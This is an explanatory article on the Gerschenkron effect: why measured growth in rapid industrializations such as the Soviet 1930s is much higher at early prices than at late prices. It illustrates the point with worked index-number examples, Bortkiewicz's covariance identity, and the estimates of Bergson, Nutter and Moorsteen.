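# The Gerschenkron effect: how the choice of prices changes measured growth in rapid industrializations

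## What is the Gerschenkron effect?

An economy whose structure is changing fast seems to grow much faster when statisticians value its output at early prices than when they use late prices. This is called the Gerschenkron effect, after Alexander Gerschenkron (1904–1978), an economic historian at Harvard. The usual example is the Soviet Union in its first decade of central planning. The American economist Abram Bergson estimated that Soviet national product in 1937 was 2.75 times its 1928 level when he valued goods at their 1928 cost, and 1.62 times when he valued them at their 1937 cost. *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955* (Harrison 2000) lists both figures. They imply average growth of about 11.9 and 5.5 percent a year over the nine years.

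The Gerschenkron effect appears when price relatives and quantity relatives are negatively correlated (Fenoaltea 2019, *Of economics and statistics*). A good's price relative is its late price divided by its early price, and its quantity relative is its late output divided by its early output. A negative correlation means that the goods whose output rose most tended to become cheaper relative to other goods. Fenoaltea accepts that this usually happens, but argues that economists have drawn the wrong lesson from it.

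### Adding tractors to cloth

A country that makes tractors and cloth has no natural unit in which to add them. Tonnes would suit a railway that had to carry both, but a tonne of cloth and a tonne of tractor have little else in common. Economists add goods up by price, and Fenoaltea gives the standard reason: prices tend to correspond both to what a good costs to make and to the benefit it yields. If a dog is worth two cats, a breeder of 100 dogs and a breeder of 200 cats have the same output. (Soviet officials set many prices with other aims in mind, which is why Bergson corrected them before he used them.)

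Nominal output is the value of a year's goods at that year's prices, so it rises with inflation even if factories make nothing more. Real output is nominal output with the price changes removed. Harrison calculates from Bergson's accounts that the Soviet price level tripled between 1928 and 1937 if weighted by the quantities of 1937, and rose more than fivefold if weighted by those of 1928. Combined with the two growth figures above, both price estimates imply that the ruble value of national product rose about eightfold, since 2.75 times three and 1.62 times a little over five both come to roughly eight. The choice of weights changes how much of that rise counts as more goods and how much as higher prices.

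A quantity index is a number that shows how much total output has grown once price changes are out of the way. The simplest kind fixes one set of prices and applies it to both years, and the obvious candidates are the prices of the first year and those of the last:

- early-price index = (late quantities at early prices) ÷ (early quantities at early prices)
- late-price index = (late quantities at late prices) ÷ (early quantities at late prices)

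Economists call the early-price version a Laspeyres index and the late-price version a Paasche index, named after two nineteenth-century German economists. An invented country with two products shows how much the two indexes can differ.

| | Tractors made | Price of a tractor | Units of cloth made | Price of a unit of cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Year 1 | 80 | 25 | 1,200 | 1 |

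At early prices, output in year 0 is worth 1,000 in tractors and 1,000 in cloth, or 2,000 in total. Output in year 1 is worth 8,000 in tractors and 1,200 in cloth, or 9,200, so the economy has grown by a factor of 4.6. At late prices, output in year 0 is worth 250 in tractors and 1,000 in cloth, or 1,250. Output in year 1 is worth 2,000 in tractors and 1,200 in cloth, or 3,200, so the economy has grown by a factor of 2.56. The quantities are the same in both calculations, but tractors make up half of year 0's output at early prices and only a fifth at late prices, so their eightfold increase weighs far more in the first calculation.

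Nominal output in this country rises from 2,000 to 3,200, or 1.6 times, which is less than either measure of real growth because tractors have become so much cheaper. Many statisticians calculate real growth by dividing nominal growth by a price index. The goods of year 0 cost 2,000 at early prices and 1,250 at late prices, so a price index weighted by early quantities falls to 0.625. Dividing 1.6 by 0.625 gives 2.56, which is the *late*-price measure of output, although the early weights make it easy to mistake for the early-price one. Harrison points out that the émigré economist Naum Jasny overlooked this. Jasny described his Soviet estimates as being in "real" prices of 1926/27, when in effect he had valued output at late prices. His figure for national income in 1937, 1.71 times the 1928 level, is therefore close to Bergson's lower estimate and far from the higher one.

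Two common methods avoid choosing between the years. One is the Fisher index, named after the American economist Irving Fisher, which is the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the early-price and late-price indexes. For the invented country, it is √(4.6 × 2.56), or 3.43.

A chained index breaks the period into short steps, measures growth over each step with updated prices, and multiplies the results together. Suppose that halfway through, the country made 30 tractors at a price of 50 and 1,100 units of cloth at 1. At the prices from the start of each step, output grows by a factor of 2.05 in the first half and 2.0 in the second, or 4.1 overall. At the prices from the end of each step, it grows by a factor of about 3.0 overall. This gap is narrower than the one between 4.6 and 2.56, and shorter steps would usually narrow it further. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis gave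 up fixed-year prices in the American national accounts in the 1990s for roughly this reason. *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective* (Dikhanov 1999) attributes the change to how acute the problem had become.

Harrison warns that chaining offsets the drift of a fixed early-price index by an unpredictable amount. Chaining also needs prices for every step, and the price series for Soviet industry have gaps. Scholars of the Soviet economy have therefore mostly had to work with a few benchmark years, which leaves the full difference between growth at early prices and growth at late prices.

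### The Soviet growth claims

The Soviet government began its first five-year plan, which focused on machinery and heavy industry, in 1928. According to official figures, industrial production in 1937 was about 4.5 times its 1928 level, and machinery production was 11 times its 1928 level. By 1950, after a devastating war, national income had supposedly risen more than eightfold since 1928 and industrial production more than elevenfold.

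Hodgman (1953), in *Soviet Machinery Output*, links Western interest in these numbers to the Soviet Union's rise as a great power and to the wish to see how a centrally directed economy performed, particularly one that poorer countries might copy. He says suspicion of the numbers arose because, until 1950, the Soviet authorities published total industrial output in prices that were nominally those of 1926–27, before the first plan. Harrison calls these plan prices because managers had to meet production targets measured in them.

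A price list that old provides early prices for every later year, so the official figures were subject to the effect from the start. They also had other faults. Rosefielde (2003), in *Tea Leaves and Productivity*, compares the official growth rate of national income for 1928–37, 16.7 percent a year, with the 11.9 percent that Bergson found using his own early prices. Bergson's figure already includes the full effect of early prices, so the choice of price year cannot explain the difference.

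### Gerschenkron and the dollar index

*Alexander Gerschenkron* (Fishlow, 2003) traces the career that led Gerschenkron to the question. Born in Odessa, he fled the Bolshevik Revolution with his father in 1920 and settled in Vienna. He took a degree in economics there, worked for a Belgian motorcycle firm, and then became deeply involved in Social Democratic politics until the party's destruction in 1934. He left Austria in 1938, the year Germany annexed it, and a professor he had once helped with research brought him to Berkeley. In late 1944 he moved to the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, which had few people who could read Soviet sources closely, and rose to head its international section. Harvard gave him a chair in 1948.

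Gerschenkron is better known for arguing that countries which industrialize late do so in their own way, with banks or the state supplying what the market has not. That theory of what causes growth is separate from the Gerschenkron effect, which concerns only how growth is measured, and either could be true without the other.

Gerschenkron was still at the Federal Reserve when he published "The Soviet Indices of Industrial Production" in November 1947. According to Harrison's summary, he thought that the Soviet statisticians' method was faulty, not that they were inventing their totals. The fault lay in how new products got their plan prices. A machine that no factory had made in 1926/27 had no price from that year, so it entered the index at a later one. That price was too high because it reflected both the cost of making the first few units, before mass production brought the cost down,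 and the general inflation since 1926/27. The faster the number of such machines grew, the more they inflated the total.

This problem is closely related to the Gerschenkron effect but distinct from it. It comes from putting the wrong price on a good, which a more careful statistician could in principle correct, whereas the gap in the tractor example remains even when every price is right.

At Harvard, Gerschenkron tried measuring Soviet output without ruble prices. In *A dollar index of Soviet machinery output, 1927-28 to 1937* (1951), he valued Soviet machines at American prices of 1939, with the help of Alexander Erlich. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, published the study. Using one foreign price list for every year kept Soviet inflation and the pricing of new products from affecting measured growth. By this measure, Soviet machinery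 output grew 5.25 times between 1927/28 and 1937, less than half the official elevenfold increase.

The two figures differ slightly in coverage, since the official one includes military machinery and the dollar index does not. Hodgman also found an apparent arithmetical error in the farm machinery figures. Correcting it would raise growth from 4.45 to 4.88 times in a second version of the index, which measured value added (output less the materials used). Neither the difference in coverage nor the apparent error explains much of the gap between the two figures.

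*A dollar index of Soviet petroleum output, 1927-28 to 1937* (Gerschenkron and Nimitz, 1952) extended the method to oil, and *A dollar index of Soviet electric-power output* (Gerschenkron, 1954) extended it to electricity. RAND wanted the series to help put a dollar value on the Soviet Union's current industrial and military output, as well as to assess the 1930s.

Fishlow credits the machinery study with showing that the high Soviet growth rates came from "inappropriate technique" rather than false statistics. That is a little too generous, at least if the technique is the use of early prices. A dollar index both changes the price year and removes the effect of overpriced new products, so the drop from 11 to 5.25 cannot show how much each contributed.

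Gerschenkron also measured the growth of machinery output in the United States between 1899 and 1939, once at 1899 prices and once at 1939 prices. In his results, which Dikhanov reproduces, output in 1939 was 15.4 times its 1899 level at 1899 prices (7.1 percent growth a year), but just under twice that level at 1939 prices (1.7 percent a year). This is the cleaner evidence in the study because the United States had no plan prices and no ministry with a target to meet, so the whole difference comes from the choice of price year.

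The Fisher index for American machinery would be about 5.5. Gerschenkron would not use it because he saw nothing meaningful in the geometric mean of two numbers so far apart. He wrote that the difference should be "accepted and taken into account rather than disguised" by an average. Most later economists have taken a less strict position.

Later authors disagree on which of the two works first stated the effect. Fenoaltea cites the 1947 article, while Dikhanov traces the term to the American calculation of 1951, and Fishlow also ties the name to the 1951 study. These accounts may be compatible, since the effect could have been stated in 1947 and named after the later study. Rosefielde cites the 1947 article in connection with experiments on how sensitive Soviet growth was to prices, which suggests that the idea was already in use. Harrison, however, does not credit the article when he defines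 the effect, and cites it instead for the argument about new products. The date of the first statement is therefore uncertain, but the 1951 study has a better claim to be the first full demonstration, because its American figures compare a single country's output at the prices of two different years, without the complication of Soviet statistics.

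## Why does output grow faster at early prices than at late prices?

Gerschenkron's two figures for the growth of American machinery output differ by a factor of almost eight. Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz had already published the arithmetic behind such gaps in 1923. He showed that the gap depends on how unevenly prices changed, how unevenly quantities changed, and how closely the two sets of changes were related. Stuvel (1989), in *Von Bortkiewicz Formulae*, ranks this among the most remarkable achievements of index-number theory.

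### Bortkiewicz's identity

For each good, let w be its share of the value of early output, x its price relative and y its quantity relative. In the invented country of tractors and cloth, both goods have w = 0.5. Tractors have x = 0.25 and y = 8, while cloth has x = 1 and y = 1.2. Let X and Y be the averages of x and y weighted by w, and let Σ mean the sum over all goods.

The average quantity relative is the early-price index. A good that made up half of early output and grew eightfold adds 0.5 × 8 to the total:

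- Y = Σwy = (0.5 × 8) + (0.5 × 1.2) = 4.6

The average price relative is the price index weighted by early quantities:

- X = Σwx = (0.5 × 0.25) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.625

The value of a good's output grows by its price relative times its quantity relative, so nominal output grows by the average of those products:

- Σwxy = (0.5 × 0.25 × 8) + (0.5 × 1 × 1.2) = 1.6

As before, nominal growth divided by X is the late-price index, 2.56. The ratio between the two quantity indexes is therefore:

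- late-price index ÷ early-price index = Σwxy ÷ XY

If price changes and quantity changes were unrelated, the average of the products would equal the product of the averages, and the ratio would be 1. The covariance, C, measures how far apart they are:

- C = Σw(x − X)(y − Y) = Σwxy − XY

Multiplying out the brackets gives Σwxy − XY − XY + XY, which simplifies to the right-hand side. Replacing Σwxy with XY + C turns the ratio into 1 + C ÷ XY.

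A covariance is also the correlation, r, multiplied by the standard deviations of the two variables. A standard deviation divided by its average is a coefficient of variation, a measure of spread that does not depend on units. Writing Vx and Vy for the coefficients of variation of the price and quantity relatives gives the usual form of the identity:

- late-price index ÷ early-price index = 1 + (r × Vx × Vy)

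For tractors and cloth, each price relative lies 0.375 from the average of 0.625, so Vx is 0.600. Each quantity relative lies 3.4 from the average of 4.6, so Vy is 0.739. The correlation is exactly −1 because there are only two goods and a straight line always fits two points. The identity gives 1 − (0.600 × 0.739) = 0.557, which equals 2.56 ÷ 4.6.

The identity holds for any list of prices and quantities, whether a market or a ministry produced them, so it does not depend on a theory of behavior. Economics is needed only to explain the sign of r.

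Diewert (2020), in *Basic Index Number Theory*, derives the same result for price indexes and credits Bortkiewicz with the analysis. The proportional gap is the same for price and quantity indexes because nominal growth equals the price index with late weights times the quantity index at early prices, and also equals the price index with early weights times the quantity index at late prices. Bortkiewicz's 1923 article stated a more general theorem, but von der Lippe (2015), in *Bortkiewicz on Chain Indices and Irving Fisher's Reversal Tests*, points out that later authors, himself included, wrongly believed it compared only the two standard price indexes. His earlier note, *Covariances and relationships between price indices* (von der Lippe 2012), applies the general theorem to other pairs of indexes.

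Irving Fisher had looked for a similar relation but used an unweighted covariance, in which every good counts equally. According to von der Lippe, this is why Fisher could not show what determined the gap between the two indexes, which he supposed to be small in general. Weighting can change the sign of the covariance. Suppose that machines and food each make up 49 percent of early output and a luxury makes up the other 2 percent. Machines halve in price and triple in quantity, food does not change, and the luxury triples in price and grows sixfold in quantity. The luxury makes the unweighted correlation between price and quantity changes positive, but the weighted covariance is negative, so the late-price index (1.99) is lower than the early-price index (2.08).

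### What makes the gap larger

The table below changes one feature of the tractor example at a time. The last two rows need more than two goods, because with two goods r could only be 1 or −1. In both rows, half of early output falls to a quarter of its old price and the rest keeps its price. A different but overlapping half grows eightfold, and the rest grows by a fifth. Four-fifths of the output that became cheaper also grew eightfold in the fifth row, compared with half in the sixth.

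| Case | Vx | Vy | r | Early-price index | Late-price index | Late ÷ early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.600 | 0.739 | −1 | 4.60 | 2.56 | 0.557 |
| Tractor price falls only to 50 | 0.333 | 0.739 | −1 | 4.60 | 3.47 | 0.754 |
| Tractor price falls to 10 | 0.818 | 0.739 | −1 | 4.60 | 1.82 | 0.395 |
| Tractor output rises only to 20 | 0.600 | 0.250 | −1 | 1.60 | 1.36 | 0.850 |
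| Price falls and output growth partly matched | 0.600 | 0.739 | −0.6 | 4.60 | 3.38 | 0.734 |
| Price falls and output growth unrelated | 0.600 | 0.739 | 0 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 1.000 |

Because the two spreads multiply, a large one cannot produce a gap on its own. The indexes agree if all prices rise in the same proportion (Vx is zero), however much the mix of output changes, or if all quantities grow in the same proportion (Vy is zero), however much relative prices change. Diewert states that a gap requires disproportionate movements in both prices and quantities. General inflation alone therefore does not affect the gap. Tripling every late price triples both X and the standard deviation of x, leaving their ratio unchanged.

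The identity can also be used to draw some conclusions from published indexes when the underlying data are missing. Gerschenkron's American machinery figures give a late-to-early ratio of about 0.13, so r × Vx × Vy must be about −0.87. Since r cannot go below −1, the product of the two coefficients of variation must be at least 0.87. If they were equal, each would be at least 0.93, so the typical deviation from the average price change would be at least 93% as large as the average, and the same would be true for quantities.

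Prices and quantities usually diverge more over longer periods, so a chained index, which links shorter steps, tends to narrow the gap. If both coefficients of variation are half as large in each of two short steps as in one long step, their product in each short step is a quarter as large, and the two steps together have roughly half the gap. In the tractor example, chaining raises the late-to-early ratio from 0.557 to 0.73.

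That reasoning assumes that prices and quantities move steadily in one direction. Bortkiewicz, who disliked chained indexes, built an example in which they do not. The prices of two goods start at 2 and 1, switch to 1 and 2, and end at 6 and 3. Both prices have tripled, so any direct comparison of the first and last periods gives that result. With the quantities he chose, a chained index puts final prices at only about 2.2 times their starting level, whether the weights for each step come from its start or its end. The two chained results are close to each other but both are wrong, so a small gap between indexes does not prove that either is accurate.

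### Why goods that become cheaper usually grow faster

Technical progress reaches some industries before others. An industry that learns to make its product with less labor and material can sell it for less relative to other goods, and buyers then use more of it in place of goods that have not become cheaper. Fenoaltea uses this to explain why changes in relative prices and quantities are normally negatively correlated in practice. Dikhanov adds the opposite case, in which a sudden rise in a good's price leads people to consume less of it.

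Causation can also run from quantity to price. A factory that makes its first tractors in small batches has high costs per tractor, which fall as workers gain experience and fixed costs are spread over more units. If a government expands tractor production for reasons unrelated to price, tractors may become cheaper as a result. The correlation is negative in this case too, and the identity does not show which change came first. A planned economy could therefore have had a large Gerschenkron effect even if its planners ignored relative prices.

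Official prices in a planned economy could also hide the effect, because they need not follow costs. If officials froze relative prices while the cost of machinery fell sharply, and a statistician used those prices in the formula, Vx would be zero and the two indexes would match, even though the conditions that normally create a gap were present.

Fenoaltea's estimates for Italian engineering between 1871 and 1911 show the effect of uneven progress within a single industry. The making of new machines and other new goods became much more productive, while maintenance remained handwork and hardly changed. New production grew 10.4 times and maintenance 1.6 times. At 1871 prices, new production made up 45 percent of the industry's 1871 output, and the industry grew 5.56 times. At 1911 prices, its 1871 share was only 18.5 percent, and the industry grew 3.23 times. These shares imply that the price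 of new production (strictly, value added per unit) fell about 72 percent relative to maintenance over the forty years. Putting that fall into the identity gives Vx of 0.53 and Vy of 0.79, and hence a late-to-early ratio of 0.58, which matches the published figures.

Computers have had a similar effect on more recent data. Diewert lists computers, other electronics, internet access and telecommunications as products whose prices fell rapidly while their quantities rose. He expects early-weighted and late-weighted indexes that include computers to diverge considerably within five years.

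Dikhanov's figures for the American economy after the Second World War are even more extreme than Gerschenkron's. Business purchases of durable equipment, which includes computers, grew 26.1 percent a year between 1959 and 1987 at 1959 prices and 4.7 percent a year at 1987 prices. Over those 28 years, purchases grew about 660-fold by the first measure and 3.6-fold by the second.

The 660 is only a rough figure. Dikhanov calculated the 26.1 percent from nominal spending growth and a price index that fell 13.6 percent a year. If prices had really fallen one percentage point less each year, the total would have been about 480. But no plausible error of that kind would bring the two figures close together. By his figures, American manufacturing as a whole grew 4.7 percent a year at early prices and 1.6 percent at late prices between 1977 and 1987, so even ten years can be enough for a substantial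 gap.

### When demand reverses the effect

All of these cases involve changes in the cost of supply. A change in demand can instead make output grow faster at late prices than at early ones. In a country that produces timber and cloth, for example, a building boom might send loggers into more remote forests, where each tree costs more to fell and transport.

| | Timber cut | Price of timber | Units of cloth made | Price of a unit of cloth |
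|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Year 1 | 150 | 20 | 1,100 | 1 |

Output grows by a factor of 1.30 at early prices (from 2,000 to 2,600) and 1.37 at late prices (from 3,000 to 4,100). Timber has become both more plentiful and more expensive relative to cloth, so late prices give more weight to the faster-growing good. In the identity, r is +1, Vx is 0.333 and Vy is 0.154, which makes the late-to-early ratio 1.051.

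Rising demand can reverse the effect only if supply can expand, but at increasing cost, and output of the good in demand grows faster than average. If the forests could yield no more than 100 units of timber, its price would rise but its output would lag behind that of cloth. The correlation would be negative again, and output would grow 1.05 times at early prices and 1.03 times at late ones. Fenoaltea describes a related case in which beaver becomes fashionable but the number of hunters is fixed, so the price rises and the catch does not. If no other good's output changed either, measured growth would be the same at early and late prices.

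At the other extreme, if producers can expand output of a good at constant cost, its price does not rise when demand increases. If relative costs stay the same throughout the economy, the indexes remain equal however much the mix of output shifts. The reversal therefore occurs only in a middle range of conditions, which helps explain why it is less familiar than the usual effect.

Economic logic allows for both the Gerschenkron effect and its opposite. Diewert calls a negative covariance between price and quantity changes the usual case "in the consumer context", where buyers move away from whatever has become more expensive. Producers with an unchanged technology do the reverse, making more of whatever has risen in price. Which effect appears in production data therefore depends on whether changes in costs outweigh changes in demand. During a rapid industrialization they usually do, because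 new methods lower the relative cost of machinery by far more than ordinary shifts in demand would raise it.

### Can the gap measure development?

If falling costs cause the gap, its size might indicate how much an economy has been transformed. Edward Ames and John Carlson put this idea in the title of their 1968 article, "Production Index Bias as a Measure of Economic Development". Jonas and Sardy published a comment on it under the same title in the same journal, *Oxford Economic Papers*, in 1969, followed by "The Gerschenkron Effect: A Re-Examination" in 1970. Fenoaltea, who cites the 1968 and 1970 articles, writes that some economists have used the effect to examine relative rates of technical change, but most simply call early-price indexes biased upward and late-price indexes biased downward.

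The gap has a serious weakness as a general measure of development because it responds to *uneven* progress. If every industry in a country halved its costs and doubled its output, total output would double by either index, but the gap would be zero and would indicate no development. A country where only one industry advanced could have a large gap despite much slower growth. A demand boom like the one in the timber example would make the gap negative even if the country were developing.

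The gap between growth at early prices and growth at late prices is hard to compare across countries because it also depends on the number of years covered and on how finely statisticians divide up the goods. If they count all machines as one good, the calculation leaves out any difference in price and output growth between cheap new models and expensive old ones. A country with detailed records may therefore seem to have undergone more technical change than a country with crude ones.

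When output grows much faster at early prices than at late prices, the gap shows that relative prices and the mix of output both changed a great deal, and that on balance the growing industries were the ones becoming cheaper. Because the covariance is a sum over goods, a historian can also calculate each industry's contribution to it, which a single ratio for the whole economy conceals. *The Gerschenkron effect, creative destruction and structural analysis* (Ljungberg 2016) discusses the effect in connection with creative destruction, in which new industries displace old ones. The gap is useful for studying that process because it reflects how unevenly industries progress, although this also makes it a poor index of development.

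## How large was the effect in Soviet data?

Valuing Soviet machinery at late prices instead of early ones cuts its measured growth between 1928 and 1937 by half or more. The same change cuts measured growth by about two-fifths for national product and by less than a fifth for civilian industry as a whole. Most of this evidence comes from four studies that economists in the United States published between 1951 and 1962. Harrison presents their results together, but the economists counted different goods and took prices from different sources, which limits how closely the results can be compared.

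### The goods and the prices

Gerschenkron came first, but his Soviet index doesn't give a pair of growth figures at early and late prices. He found growth of 5.25 times using a single price list, the American one for 1939. Dollar prices kept out Soviet inflation and gave him a common unit for heavy industry. He later measured electric power in dollars so that he could add it to the other branches.

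Gerschenkron's Soviet figure uses only one price list, so it does not show how much the choice of year matters. But he also calculated that American machinery output grew far more slowly at 1939 prices than at 1899 prices. If he had valued Soviet machines at American prices of 1899, he would probably have found much faster growth, at least for the types that already had a price in that year.

Gerschenkron also had to match American prices to Soviet machines. When he compared the levels of Soviet and American output in 1934, he used Soviet products worth $707 million, according to Hodgman. That was about a third of the $2,173 million at which he valued all Soviet machinery output that year.

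Bergson used ruble prices and measured the whole national product, including farming and services. He estimated that output in 1937 was 2.75 times its 1928 level at 1928 costs, 1.62 times at 1937 costs, and 1.60 times, or 5.4 percent growth a year, at 1950 costs. Gur Ofer's *Index Number Relativity* quotes slightly lower figures from another page of Bergson's book, 2.65 at 1928 costs and 1.54 at 1937 costs. The gap is nearly the same in both pairs, since the figure at 1937 costs is 59 percent of the figure at 1928 costs in the first pair and 58 percent in the second.

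G. Warren Nutter led a study of Soviet industry for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research institute. Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962), in *Production Indexes and Weights*, weighted physical output, such as tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity, in several ways. Civilian industrial output in 1955 was 6.8 times its 1927/28 level with 1928 weights and 4.6 times with 1955 weights.

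The lower figure comes from an index that Nutter and his colleagues weighted by employment in 1955, although it is often described as growth at 1955 prices. They also calculated a narrower index of finished civilian goods, which leaves out fuel, metals and other intermediate products and uses actual prices for both years. This index grew 5.2 times at 1928 prices and 3.8 times at 1955 prices. It is the better test of the Gerschenkron effect, although later authors usually quote the broader index.

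Richard Moorsteen studied machinery alone, in much more detail. His research for RAND, funded by the US Air Force, became a Columbia University dissertation and then a book, *Prices and production of machinery in the Soviet Union, 1928-1958* (Moorsteen 1962). He had earlier compiled Soviet wholesale prices for the most important new machines in *Prices of Tractors, Trucks, and Automobiles, U.S.S.R., 1928-1949* (Moorsteen 1953).

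The book follows 191 products. Soviet factories replaced many of their models, so Moorsteen had to decide how much of an old machine each new one was worth. According to Harrison, he found a close or exact substitute in two-thirds of cases and joined the new price directly to the old one. In others he looked for a machine that could replace the old one in at least three characteristics. Where he could not establish an equivalent, he corrected for measurable differences. For example, the International tractor was twice as heavy and powerful as the Fordson-Putilovets it replaced, so he assumed it was worth twice as much to its user. He thought Soviet industry's technical conservatism and long production runs made the problem less severe.

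Nutter had only 38 series for the main kinds of machinery, all in physical units. Such counts miss much of the improvement when a factory switches to a heavier or more powerful model within the same category. Nutter described any index of Soviet machinery as "largely arbitrary and unreliable".

The table gives the paired results, with Gerschenkron's American figures for comparison. Periods shown as beginning in 1928 start from the economic year 1927/28 in the two machinery studies and in Nutter's other indexes.

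| Study | Output measured | Period | Growth at early prices (times) | Growth at late prices (times) | Late ÷ early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson | National product | 1928–37 | 2.75 | 1.62 | 0.59 |
| Bergson | National product | 1937–50 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 0.97 |
| Nutter and colleagues | Civilian industry (late weights from employment) | 1928–55 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 0.67 |
| Nutter and colleagues | Finished civilian goods | 1928–55 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.73 |
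| Nutter and colleagues | Civilian machinery | 1928–55 | 24.4 | 6.9 | 0.28 |
| Moorsteen | Civilian machinery | 1928–55 | 61.5 | 18.0 | 0.29 |
| Moorsteen | Civilian machinery | 1928–37 | 17.9 | 8.9 | 0.50 |
| Moorsteen | Civilian machinery | 1937–55 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.92 |
| Gerschenkron | American machinery | 1899–1939 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 0.13 |

Nutter and Moorsteen differ widely on how much Soviet machinery output grew. Moorsteen's figure for 1955 is two and a half times Nutter's at 1928 prices, and the difference is about as large at 1955 prices. Yet growth at 1955 prices is 28 percent of growth at 1928 prices in Nutter's data and 29 percent in Moorsteen's. Failing to account for better models seems to lower measured growth by a similar proportion at either set of prices, so most of the error cancels out in the ratio. The size of the Gerschenkron effect in Soviet machinery is therefore better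 established than the growth in machinery output.

The American late-to-early ratio of 0.13 is lower than any of the Soviet ratios, but it covers forty years, so the average fall was about 5 percent a year. In Moorsteen's Soviet figures for 1928–37, the ratio fell by about 7.5 percent a year. Machinery output grew by an average of 38 percent a year at 1928 prices and 27 percent at 1937 prices, so the choice of price year changed measured annual growth by more than ten percentage points.

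### Tractors and trucks

Moorsteen's data show where the difference came from. Tractors and motor vehicles rose from 1 percent of the value of Soviet machinery output in 1928 to 37 percent in 1937, even though their prices fell by more than half. Measuring output at 1928 prices therefore counts each of the many tractors and trucks made in 1937 at more than twice its 1937 price.

A simplified calculation shows how much of the gap these figures can explain. It assumes that tractor and vehicle prices halved and that other machinery prices did not change. Out of every 100 rubles of machinery made in 1937, the 37 rubles of tractors and vehicles would have cost 74 at 1928 prices, bringing the total to 137. The value of 1928 output is almost the same at either set of prices because tractors and vehicles made up only 1% of it. The late-to-early ratio would then be about 100/137, or 0.73.

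To produce Moorsteen's ratio of 0.50 on their own, tractors and vehicles would have had to fall in price by about 74 percent relative to all other machinery. They actually fell by more than half, which accounts for part of the effect. Some of the rest came from other machines, which on the whole became more expensive. Machinery prices rose between 1928 and 1937 when weighted by the 1928 product mix, in which tractors and vehicles had very little weight, but fell when weighted by the 1937 mix.

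Nutter's tables show the same pattern over a longer period. The machines that Soviet factories made in 1927/28 were worth 7.2 times as much at 1955 prices as at 1928 prices, while the machines made in 1937 were worth only 2.7 times as much. For consumer goods, the increase was about 6.5 times with either year's mix. The machines that became cheap compared with clothes or food were therefore the ones that Soviet industry had barely begun to make in 1928 and was making in large numbers by 1937, not machinery in general.

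Grigorii Khanin, a Russian economist whose own estimates of Soviet growth were low, argued that Moorsteen had exaggerated these price falls by including vehicles in his price indexes too early, while factories were still moving from expensive pilot production to cheaper mass production. Khanin thought Moorsteen should have concentrated on machines already in mass production at the start, such as railway locomotives, whose prices rose. Harrison replies that new products lower the true price level even when statisticians observe no price falling, and that Moorsteen's method captured only part of this effect.

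Khanin has a point about the size of the gap, since including a pilot-stage price in the early list raises growth measured at early prices. But his remedy would remove the goods whose output rose most, and with them much of the change in Soviet industry during the decade. Moorsteen believed that his figures still overstated price increases and understated growth.

### Why the gap was in machinery

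Prices changed in every Soviet industry, but the choice of prices made a large difference to only one of the three parts of Nutter's index of finished goods that are valued at both 1928 and 1955 prices. Between 1927/28 and 1937, machinery output grew 10.3 times at 1928 prices and 3.9 times at 1955 prices. Construction materials grew 2.59 and 2.55 times, and consumer goods 1.71 and 1.69 times.

Finished goods grew 2.42 times by 1937 at 1928 prices and 1.97 times at 1955 prices. Machinery accounts for almost the whole difference, although it was only 6 percent of finished output in 1927/28 at that year's prices. If machinery had grown only 3.9 times in the calculation at 1928 prices, with everything else unchanged, the total would have grown 2.01 times.

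Total consumer goods output grew by similar amounts at 1928 and 1955 prices, but the results differ more for some product groups. Output of consumer durables grew by a factor of 23 at 1928 prices and 5.5 at 1955 prices, a gap as wide as the one in machinery. This gap hardly affects the total because durables were half a percent of consumer goods at the start. Textiles and related products grew more at 1955 prices, by a factor of 1.51 compared with 1.41 at 1928 prices. Within that group, the products whose output rose faster tended to become relatively more expensive, so late prices gave them more weight.

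Nutter and colleagues also valued a fixed list of raw and basic industrial materials at seven sets of prices, three of them Russian or Soviet (1913, 1928 and 1955) and four American (1914, 1929, 1939 and 1954). Output grew by a factor of 2.4 between 1927/28 and 1937 by the highest measure and 2.05 by the lowest. Later American prices did not consistently give slower growth, since the highest of the four American results comes from 1954 prices. A tonne of coal or steel was much the same product in 1937 as in 1928, and no material came close to the tractor's combination of a sharply falling price and rapidly rising output.

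The gap for national product is harder to explain by machinery alone. Bergson's late-to-early ratio for 1928–37 is 0.59, whereas Nutter's ratio for finished goods is 0.82 over the same years, even though Nutter's late prices are from 1955. Machinery must have been a smaller part of the whole economy than of industrial output, so something outside industry widened the gap in Bergson's estimates.

The likely cause is the shift from farming to industry. According to Ofer, the Soviet economy moved from agriculture to industry in the 1930s, while industry itself moved from small-scale consumer production to heavy manufacturing, construction and transport. Mass production made heavy manufactured goods cheaper relative to both farm products and light industrial goods. A measure of industrial output includes only the shift within industry, while national product includes both shifts. Statements that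 the Soviet gap was "in machinery" are therefore right about industry but too narrow for the whole economy.

### Why most of it came before 1937

Bergson's figures suggest that the effect nearly disappeared after 1937. Between 1937 and 1950, national product grew by a factor of 1.50 at 1937 costs and 1.45 at 1950 costs, or 3.2 and 2.9 percent a year. In Moorsteen's data, machinery output grew by a factor of 3.5 from 1937 to 1955 at 1937 prices and 3.3 at 1955 prices. These gaps are a small fraction of those for the first nine years of planning, even though the periods are longer.

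Harrison and Ofer give the same reason, which is that the most intense structural change was over by 1937. The growth rates in *Aggregative Growth Trends* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman 1962) support them. From 1928 to 1937, output of transport equipment grew 42.3 percent a year, all civilian machinery 31.0 percent, fuel and electricity 18.0 percent, food 6.9 percent and textiles 3.3 percent. Over nine years that is a 24-fold rise for transport equipment and a rise of a third for textiles. (The rates for this period use 1928 weights, so valuing output at later prices would bring the machinery figures down.)

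By the early 1950s, machinery was no longer growing fastest. Between 1950 and 1955, output of civilian machinery grew 2.6 percent a year and transport equipment 1.2 percent, while food and textiles each grew about 9 percent. Even if trucks were still becoming cheaper relative to cloth, the negative correlation between price changes and output growth that produces the effect had weakened or disappeared.

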